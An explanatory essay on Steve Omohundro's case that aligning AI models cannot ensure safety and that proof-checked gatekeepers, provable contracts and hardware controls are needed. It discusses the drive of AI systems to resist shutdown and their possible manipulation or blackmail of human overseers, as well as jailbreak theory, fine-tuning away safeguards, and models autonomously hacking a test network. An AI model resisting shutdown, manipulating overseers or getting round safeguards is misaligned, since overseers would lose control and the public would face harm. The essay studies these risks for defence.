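# Steve Omohundro's case that aligning AI models is not enough for safety

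## What Omohundro claims and how he came to it

Steve Omohundro is a physicist and computer scientist who has written about the risks of advanced AI since 2007. In the London Futurists podcast episode *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*, the hosts introduce him as a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois and research scientist at Meta who now heads Beneficial AI Research, an organisation that works on AI safety. He argues that training AI models to behave well cannot by itself keep people safe, because nobody can ensure that every copy of every capable model has had such training and kept its effects. Any AI must act through hardware, software and institutions, and he wants these to block harmful actions whichever model proposes them, with mathematical proof to guarantee that the block holds.

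Suppose a company successfully trains a model to refuse anyone who asks for help breaking into a hospital's computers. Someone then obtains a copy of the model, retrains it on examples of giving that help, and runs it at home. The company's own copy still refuses, but that doesn't protect the hospital from the retrained one.

The example depends on how developers build these systems. A language model consists mostly of *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A much smaller program uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called *open-weight*. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model, costs far less than training from scratch and can add or remove behaviours.

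*Value alignment* means training a model to act on human values and intentions of its own accord. The best-known technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model's weights so that it produces outputs with high predicted ratings. RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, and nothing protects the weights it changes from later fine-tuning, so the behaviour of a copy depends heavily on who trained it last.

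### Restraint inside the model and outside it

In his November 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes alignment as the attempt to create models "that constrain themselves" and judges it "only partially successful so far". He finds it "more trustable" to surround a risky model with software that checks each proposed action against safety rules before carrying it out. This software, which he calls a gatekeeper, checks only the action and needs no information about the model's values.

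Omohundro's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo is an agent because it chooses its own moves in order to win. It endangers nobody, without needing to be trained to care about people, because it can only place stones on a board. AlphaGo is an easy case because the board is small and the rules are complete. An AI agent with a web browser and a bank account has no such limits on its actions, and Omohundro's proposal amounts to building them.

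### From the basic drives to provable contracts

Omohundro first became known for arguing that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, even if no person intends it. He made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His reasoning was that the same few means are useful for almost any goal. A system does better at its goal if it improves itself, if nobody changes the goal or corrupts its measure of success, if nobody switches it off, and if it gathers resources and uses them efficiently.

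A January 2016 post for his think tank, Self-Aware Systems, illustrates this with a chess robot. A robot can't play chess while it is turned off, so one whose goal is to play good chess should keep itself from being turned off. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

In the same post, his remedy still included "goals which are aligned with human values". He wrote that he had seen no evidence that this was extremely hard, but warned that simple proposals tend to bring the old behaviour back in a more complicated form. His view today is quite different. He still cites the drives, but his newer argument doesn't depend on them, because a person who means harm can supply the goal to any model that is capable enough.

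Omohundro wrote about mathematical proof before he wrote about his doubts about alignment training. The slides of Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties that a designer might prove of a program before running it, such as that it will use only specified resources or shut down reliably in specified conditions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human powers of thought.) In February 2013, in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, he called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing a system's safety. In a companion post published the same day, *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, he wrote that the computing infrastructure of the future "must protect against harmful autonomous systems". Both posts drew on his journal paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), which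 covers provably safe but limited systems first, and then harmful systems and ways to stop them.

Under the "scaffolding" plan, developers would begin with tightly constrained systems, whose safety is simple to specify, and use them to help build more powerful ones, with "provable confidence of safety at each step", as he put it in Self-Aware Systems' *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015). Much of this early work concerned proofs about the AI program itself.

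Omohundro drew on cryptocurrency for a way to restrain AI from outside. A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. On Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, the program runs on the ledger and moves money when the contract's conditions are met, without a court having to order the payment. In *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) called such contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems. The rules he had in mind were mundane. Self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road, automated businesses should obey securities law, and automated markets should levy the right taxes. He proposed this tentatively and ended by asking for "many new insights". In an entry on his website the following March, Omohundro (2015) called for extending the human legal code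 to smart contracts and autonomous entities.

If a contract contains a mistake, automatic enforcement carries out the mistake too. In August 2016 Omohundro listed the first "Decentralized Autonomous Organization", an organisation built from smart contracts, among recent warnings. It had lost $56 million through a bug in one of its contracts. In the 2025 essay he notes that many organisations now pay for *formal verification* of their contracts, meaning a mathematical proof that the program, as modelled, meets a precise statement of what it must do. The need to check the contracts themselves connects his interest in them with his interest in proof.

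By 2023 the developers of the leading chatbots were relying on RLHF, an alignment method. In the summary of a talk at MIT that May, Omohundro called alignment methods "very important" but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees of safety. In September he and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published the fullest statement of the programme, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), in which they wrote of alignment: "While this is valuable, we believe it is inadequate for human safety". The reason they stressed was that open-source AI is plentiful and people can use it maliciously. They proposed to deploy powerful AI only as code that carries a proof of its own compliance, and to fit dangerous devices with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it.

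Online readers of the paper pressed Omohundro on whether the scheme implicitly relied on trustworthy AI. He answered in October 2023 that trustworthy AIs would be nice to have, but that he thought it "a mistake to depend on them". He noted that groups with differing intentions were already releasing open models, and that others were working to strip the safety features from commercial ones. By the summer of 2024 he had grown impatient, writing that alignment and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) were valuable but "do nothing to address" the hundreds of millions of open-source AIs that people can easily fine-tune for cyberattacks.

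The 2025 essay, *Regulating AGI*, keeps the programme but changes its emphasis. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro envisaged a world in which "the only AGI that ever gets deployed consists of proof-carrying code", and they expected that such code would generally not be a neural network. In *Regulating AGI* the AI may remain an opaque, untrusted network, provided that it submits a proof with each action it proposes. Omohundro writes of people reliably using "untrusted and unaligned AGI for the benefit of humanity". The 2023 paper already contained this idea, but the 2025 essay makes it central. AI developers would have less to do under this approach, because they would not have to turn their models into verified code first.

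Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Provable AI Safety* (2026), a talk by Omohundro listed on 23 February 2026, is probably older than its date. He gave a talk with the same title in the same series in May 2024, and the organisers listed a talk by Yoshua Bengio, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* (2026), on the same day in February, which suggests a batch of old recordings. According to the abstract for the 2024 event, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Provable AI Safety* (2024), the laws of physics and mathematical proof are "the only two guaranteed principles" for constraining powerful AGI, and the approach "will require many new ideas".

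### The three claims

Omohundro tends to present his case as a single argument. It contains three claims, and a reader could accept one and reject the next:

1. Alignment is not sufficient for safety.
2. Enforcement outside the model is necessary.
3. Formal proof is the only form of enforcement that people can rely on.

Omohundro has consistently argued since 2023 that alignment is not enough for safety, for two reasons. The first is that present alignment methods work imperfectly, though he concedes with the words "so far" in the 2025 essay that better methods might fix this. The second reason is stronger because no advance in training technique would fix the problem it describes, which is that aligning one copy of a model does nothing about the copies other people control.

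He and Tegmark say outside enforcement is necessary: "We need an infrastructure that provably protects humanity against harm." This does not follow just from alignment being insufficient, since companies might guard their weights better or governments might forbid the release of dangerous models. Their case also depends heavily on the premise that "normal political or corporate processes cannot stop these problems", which they support with two incidents from 2023. They want outside enforcement in addition to work on the models, and ask for safety in both the AGIs and the infrastructure.

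The claim about proof varies in strength within the 2023 paper. The title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", while the abstract calls them the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. Later, the approach is "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk", and in the summary it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. Guaranteeing safety is different from avoiding disaster, and the authors themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence of safety. If a guarantee means a proof, it is close to a truism that only proof can guarantee anything. The stronger claim, that disaster is likely without proofs, depends on the further claim that a system without a proof of safety has a flaw and that a powerful adversary will find it.

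In 2024 Omohundro told critics that the general approach was "not optional", and in an essay early in 2025 he wrote that any approach to safety that works against powerful AIs must use formal methods. He is sometimes milder. In the same 2024 discussion he granted that people will probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time, though he insisted that every unproven part is a potential vulnerability. In the 2025 essay he describes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a joint paper of 2024, as covering "a broader spectrum of safety guarantees" than his paper with Tegmark.

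Critics attribute to Omohundro some positions he does not hold. He argues that a system which really is safe has a proof of its safety, and that people gain a great deal by writing the proof down where that is practical. In 2024 he complained that readers had reversed the implication and taken him to mean that formal methods can deliver any safety property one might wish for. He does not dismiss research into the inner workings of neural networks either, and expects it to make the task much easier, though not to remove the danger from malicious AI. He and Tegmark acknowledge that some components of their scheme do not yet exist. He raised the most awkward caveat himself in the 2011 slides: "Proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model". By "model" he meant the mathematical description of a program's hardware, software and environment, and he added that engineers had not designed the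 hardware of the day to be described accurately in this way.

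## Why he thinks training a model's values is not enough

Omohundro's case that alignment is insufficient comes down to four premises, spread over several papers and online replies:

1. Training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it.
2. Model weights get out, through theft, leaks or deliberate release.
3. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model.
4. A few hostile users can do great harm, because today's infrastructure is full of flaws that capable models can find.

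Perfect training of the developer's own copy would answer only the first.

### Training reduces bad behaviour without removing it

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that methods like RLHF "diminish but don't eliminate harmful behaviors". The mathematical case for this comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a behaviour with any probability at all, some prompt will bring it out.

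They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a chosen behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They then treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. Alignment training makes α small. But a prompt changes the shares, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have written it. Each sentence typical of P₋ acts as evidence for P₋ and so increases its share.

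Two more quantities complete the set-up. On average, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must raise the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋ by more than some amount β. And P₋ must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The theorem then states that for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is

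(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 7 and ε is 0.1. Three and a half sentences are then enough for the attacker. If better training makes the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only one more sentence. These values of α and β lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

They also tried the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained with RLHF. Its score fell as the prompts grew longer, and the drop came at about three sentences, roughly the length the theory predicts. The behaviours they tested, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, were mild. They found that β was about five times larger in the RLHF model than in the same kind of model before RLHF. From this they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

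The theorem's assumption that α is above zero is safe for real models, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. Its assumption that the leftover probability belongs to a coherent bad source, one that stays bad under every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source however long the text runs, is less obvious. Wolf and colleagues present their mixture as one way to model the problem and leave more realistic assumptions to later work. They also note that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail, and they recommend methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. The proof doesn't cover those methods, or a separate program that reads the conversation and cuts it off. The theorem also concerns only what a model is disposed to write, so it doesn't show that an attacker could get knowledge the model lacks.

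Recent measurements fit the premise. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still get through, which is little comfort against someone who can try many times.

Researchers at Anthropic have found evidence for and against this premise. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is the best evidence against the premise, because the training carried over to situations quite unlike the ones it used. But when they trained models directly on cases like the test, scores on that test improved and results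 on separate audits did not. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So developers can sometimes nearly eliminate a misbehaviour on a test, but they don't yet have a reliable way to know whether it is gone everywhere else.

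### Weights get out

The usual example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a copy online, and Meta had no way to recall it.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that such losses are not inevitable. He concedes that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and that states will spend heavily on attacks. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He also concedes that a company that tightened its security drastically and alone would slow its research and lose ground to competitors. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, and he expects that this won't be enough to stop the most sophisticated states.

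He proposes guarding the weights rather than trying to guard everything. A person can memorise an algorithmic idea and leave with it, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill a few terabytes. Almost nobody needs direct access to them, since users and even most researchers only have to send inputs and receive outputs. Engineers can therefore limit how fast data leaves the data centre. At a cap of one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to transfer. Brundage would also require several people to approve any transfer. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure web traffic, which organisations routinely protect even though a stolen one could be worth billions.

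Companies could build what he was describing, but they have not finished doing so. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple said that current technology could not reach the top level of the RAND Corporation's five-level scale for securing model weights. Dalrymple, who until recently ran a British research programme on AI containment and proof, expected that to change within a few years.

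Better security would make theft harder, but the premise doesn't depend on theft, because many developers publish their weights on purpose, as Meta itself did with Llama 2. Brundage thinks the public benefits a lot from some of these releases. Weight security can delay the day when anyone can get the most capable models. How much that delay helps depends on how far published models lag behind the most capable ones.

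### Whoever holds the weights can retrain them

Wolf and colleagues incidentally showed that fine-tuning can remove a published model's good behavior. They needed a badly behaved model to stand in for P₋ in their experiments, and made one by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat, the same model whose alignment they were testing.

Researchers have looked for safeguards that last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports one of the more encouraging results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, so their models never learned it. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. It is also hard to see how a developer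 could do the same for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and debugging software already has most of the skills needed.

Developers can also reply that a retrained model is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them for harmful tasks to see how dangerous they could become. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned models still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, in biology and cybersecurity.

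That reassurance holds only for one moment. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, and in mid-2026 Dalrymple put American companies' lead over China at "months". He expected it to shrink to weeks or days within a few years. If the lag stays about this short, a dangerous ability in a closed model today will probably soon appear in open models that anyone can retrain.

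### A few hostile users are enough

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that every AGI would probably be able to hack systems as well as the best human hackers of the day. Omohundro later argued that even a few attackers would then matter a great deal. A system that works almost all the time is reliable for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the rare input that breaks it. The threat of fines or prison also does little to deter someone who can release harmful AI agents anonymously.

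The strongest recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated network built for attack exercises. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

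| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin reports that AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

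Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders and the setup error weaken the result as evidence for Omohundro, but the missing safeguards don't, because his argument is about people who hold the weights and have trained the refusals away. However, neither Astra model is open-weight, so the result is relevant to his premise only to the extent that open models catch up.

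Tests on real software show more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a suite that tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

Attackers already use open models. On 3 November 2026, British officials were still saying that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It put the falling costs down largely to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or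 illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported. (The resellers provide illicit access to closed models.)

The best reply to this premise also comes from the NCSC's account. None of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and the agency thinks established security practice still works for organisations that follow it. AI also helps with repairs. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that people were finding and fixing flaws "faster than ever", and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. AISI used a range of leading models to search its own research platform for flaws for two weeks, and fixed several real problems, including one that let malicious users impersonate others. On this view, hostile users with capable models are a reason to patch quickly. Omohundro could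 answer that an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

### How far the laboratories agree with him

In *path to astra*, OpenAI treats trained refusals as one layer of a "safeguard stack" and doesn't claim that training alone prevents misuse. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, and it monitors activity across conversations instead of judging each one alone. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rates the model as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety thresholds. That decision makes sense only if the company trusts the layers around the model as well as the model's values.

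So he and OpenAI agree on more than his criticism of alignment might suggest, but they disagree about where the safeguards should be. OpenAI's monitoring and account limits protect the public only from people who use OpenAI's own service. Tegmark and Omohundro want their hardware checks to keep working even after a model's weights are public.

Omohundro also wants a different kind of assurance than test statistics provide. He considers statistics like a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of test prompts weak evidence that a model will withstand adversaries, who choose their own inputs. OpenAI can still reasonably treat that rate as progress.

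Brundage's agenda lies between the two. He wants to keep the weights of the most capable models inside the data centre. This would protect people from the copies it stops from getting out, but not from models that developers have already published.

### Dalrymple's rival answer

David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who used to share much of Omohundro's outlook, disagrees with him more fundamentally. He was a lead author of the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, and he set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme planned to treat unsafe AI like uranium, keeping it in an engineered containment vessel and letting out only products that came with proofs. By mid-2026 he had left the programme and estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at below 5%, down from between 70% and 80% in 2022.

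In the interview, Dalrymple gives two reasons for changing course. The first is political. From 2022 to 2025, he worked on the assumption that governments would coordinate to ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used AI safely. He now thinks this is unachievable, mainly because China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment gives each side reason to doubt that the other would slow down. He still thinks containment is technically feasible for narrow uses. The lack of coordination is a problem for Omohundro's remedy more than for his diagnosis, since putting checks in everybody's hardware would require a great deal of it.

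His other reason is that alignment has gone better than he expected. For years he has questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were. He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one direction, so training on almost any virtue should pull the whole character towards good. He says that if people knew every ordinary alignment technique that works, the chance of a misaligned AI would be about zero.

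That denies Omohundro's first premise, at least in the long run. Dalrymple admits that the evidence is thin. He says of his conversations with the models that "I can't even transfer the evidence", and he tells listeners not to adopt his confidence on that basis. Lindsey's finding that character training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts also counts against his view. And if good traits do occur together, and bad traits do too, someone who retrains a model for one harmful purpose may get a thoroughly bad model.

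Dalrymple thinks rogue AI is now unavoidable, but that a coalition of aligned AIs can contain it. He expects many aligned systems that want similar things and can cooperate, while each rogue system has its own aims. If twenty AIs work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of turning against its users, he says, a majority will never do so at once. This holds if their failures are independent, but twenty copies of one model may fail for the same reason on the same day. When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this, Dalrymple answered that different system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) would probably provide enough diversity, and that different weights would be better still.

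The aligned AIs in this plan would still give one another formal proofs, and they would spend part of their time writing verified operating systems and browsers. Omohundro wants much the same infrastructure, but without depending on trustworthy AIs to supply it.

They disagree largely about whether defenders with more and better AI can outpace a few attackers. Dalrymple thinks cyberattack is unusual because people can fundamentally defend against it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less hopeful about the near term. He argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

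Dalrymple largely agrees with Omohundro about the near term. The coalition doesn't exist yet, and he calls how it would start "a bit of a gap in my strategy". He thinks it will need at least several months, and probably a year or two, before it can defend anyone. In the meantime, he thinks it is bad on balance for people to have ever more capable open models without safeguards, and he would like the United States and China to agree to stop publishing them. He expects the damage from cyberattacks to accelerate significantly over the next couple of years, much of it due to open models, and he doesn't know whether anyone can do anything about it.

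## How safety would be enforced outside the model

Omohundro wants a checkpoint between every AI and whatever it could use to do harm. As Omohundro describes it in *Regulating AGI*, the checkpoint works in four steps:

1. People write a *specification*, a precise, machine-readable statement of what a system must or must not do.
2. An AI that nobody needs to trust proposes an action or a design, and attaches a proof that it meets the specification.
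3. A small program that people do trust, the gatekeeper, checks the proof.
4. The device acts only if the proof passes.

Suppose the specification for a factory robot is that its arm never moves faster than one metre per second. The AI submits a list of motor commands, along with a proof, based on the equations of the arm's motion, that the speed stays within the limit.

People take part only in the first step, because Omohundro wants them to define the process rather than supervise it. Many regulators would prefer to keep "humans in the loop", with a person overseeing what the AI does, but he thinks people are too slow for this and that an AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them.

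Tegmark and Omohundro give names to the parts of the scheme:

- *Proof-carrying code* is software that carries a proof of its own compliance. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for much simpler properties.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is equipment that provably meets a specification. One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key.
- A *provable contract* extends the smart contract from payments to drones, robots and laboratory machines, with secure hardware doing the checking.
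- A *provable meta-contract* controls how people create and change other contracts. It might set the voting procedure for an amendment, or require every contract to obey local law.

For some rules, a contract can check a cryptographic signature instead of a proof from the AI. Either way, the builders of the device must prove that it never acts unless the check has passed.

### Why checking is easier than finding

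People can trust the gatekeeper only if it is simple enough to inspect. Fortunately, checking a formal proof is simple. The proof is a list of lines, and each line must either be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker goes down the list and tests each line. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of about 300 lines of Python for Metamath, a language that can express mainstream mathematics. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. (The 2025 essay links to a 708-line version.)

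Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If every step offered two choices, there would be 2^(2n) candidate proofs of length 2n. A good mathematician cuts this down by guessing a halfway result and proving each half separately, which leaves 2·2^n candidates. For n = 20, the number falls from about 1.1 trillion to 2.1 million. This count leaves out choosing the halfway result, which Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at.

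In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A more intelligent AI will find proofs that people can't, but its intelligence doesn't help it get a false proof past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would let the AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

Checking programs needn't slow a computer down much. An operating system can keep a record of which programs it has already checked. Cryptographers have also found ways to compress a long proof into a short certificate, and some of these methods let a company prove that its product complies without revealing how the product works.

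### A worked example: the DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence the user enters. Omohundro complained in 2024 that anyone could buy one for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it made. He suggested that the machines should make only sequences that a biosafety board or similar authority has approved.

The board would use a secret key to compute a digital signature for each approved sequence. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but producing one takes the secret key. Changing even one letter of the sequence makes the signature invalid. A chip in the synthesiser checks the signature before the machine starts, so the specification is short: the machine makes only sequences that carry a valid signature from the board.

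The owner of a machine could open it and try to bypass the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore add sensors for changes in conditions such as temperature, pressure and radiation. When the sensors detect an attack, the chip erases its cryptographic keys, a process called *zeroisation*. This stops the attacker only if the machine can't run without the keys, so Omohundro wants designers to build the protection into the machine's core operation. He and Tegmark acknowledge that this also creates a new weakness, because a vandal could set off the sensors on purpose to disable machines.

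Here is how the design fares in four cases:

| Case | What the machine does | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained stolen model asks for an unlisted sequence | Makes nothing, because the request has no valid signature | Yes |
| A thief signs a sequence with the board's stolen key | Makes the sequence | No. The signature is valid, so the machine has met its specification |
| Someone builds a machine without the checker | Makes anything | No. The proof concerns only machines built to the approved design |
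| The board approves a harmful sequence by mistake | Makes the sequence | No. The specification concerns signatures and contains no biology |

Alignment training can't deal with a model that someone later retrains, but the synthesiser stops such a model whatever its values are. The proof can also cover attempts to hack or break open the machine, but only under an *adversary model*, a set of assumptions about what attackers can do. A proof about the machine's software is enough if attackers can only send it data, but its builders also need a proof about the physical device if attackers can get hold of it.

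A model that is good at hacking might steal the signing key from the board's computers, so those computers need protection as strong as the synthesiser's. A meta-contract could require several members of the board to sign, which would make theft and careless approval harder, but it wouldn't make the members better at judging which sequences are dangerous. Omohundro accepts this limit, and told critics that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" a system that works out which sequences are safe.

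Unapproved machines are harder to deal with. Governments could control the factories and suppliers, much as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for AI chips. Investigators could also look for DNA from unapproved machines. *Synthesis Tamper-evident Attestation and Molecular Provenance (STAMP)* describes a secure chip that makes a synthesiser add a 120-letter barcode to all the DNA it produces. The barcode shows that the DNA came from a registered machine that nobody had tampered with. DNA without a barcode would look suspicious, but investigators could find it only after somebody had made it.

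### Controlling AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and then the chips that run AI, the factories that make the chips and the supply chains behind them. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug. With AI, the hardware would enforce the regulator's standards automatically.

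They consider large neural networks too messy to verify easily, but some useful rules for chips don't require anyone to understand the network:

- A program stops running after an expiry date, which the chip checks against a secure clock.
- A chip works only in permitted places, which it checks with a secure GPS module.
- A chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator issues them to an approved project, which distributes them among its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut the project down by issuing no more.

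These rules limit who can run a model, where and for how long, but not what the model does while running. A thief with stolen weights would need chips without the controls, which would be easy to find at first because companies have already sold a great many of them.

In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) hoped that governments would one day use such hardware to enforce treaties, though the governments would first have to agree to install it.

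Controls on data centres would also miss small models that run on phones and home computers. Omohundro considers these models especially hard to regulate, so he wants gatekeepers on the devices and services that an AI would act through, as well as on the chips.

### Rules about consequences

The synthesiser's specification is short because it covers only signatures. But many rules people care about concern consequences, such as the rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian. A gatekeeper can't check a rule like this without some description of how the world responds to the AI's actions.

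Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, include that description in a general framework with three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right.

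The authors grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from none to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which would encode everything humans want in every situation. The synthesiser's rule fits Level 3, a hand-written specification for a limited property. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

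The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. A small error rate in the world model can therefore greatly weaken the guarantee for a system that runs for a long time.

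In one example, engineers write an ordered set of driving rules for a self-driving car and a model of the traffic it will meet. Monitors in the car check whether the traffic model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

### How far the tools have come

In September 2024 Omohundro wrote that he had been waiting for language models to become good at proving theorems, writing verified software and translating ordinary language into formal language (*autoformalisation*). He thought o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released that week, might be the turning point.

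AI can now prove theorems at the level Omohundro was waiting for. In 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to match PhD mathematicians in about two years, and that forecast has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a language for writing formal proofs.

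Verified software is less advanced. The best-known figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. In vericoding, an AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The researchers tested nine models in three languages and usually allowed each model five attempts at a task.

| Language | Tasks that at least one model solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
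|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

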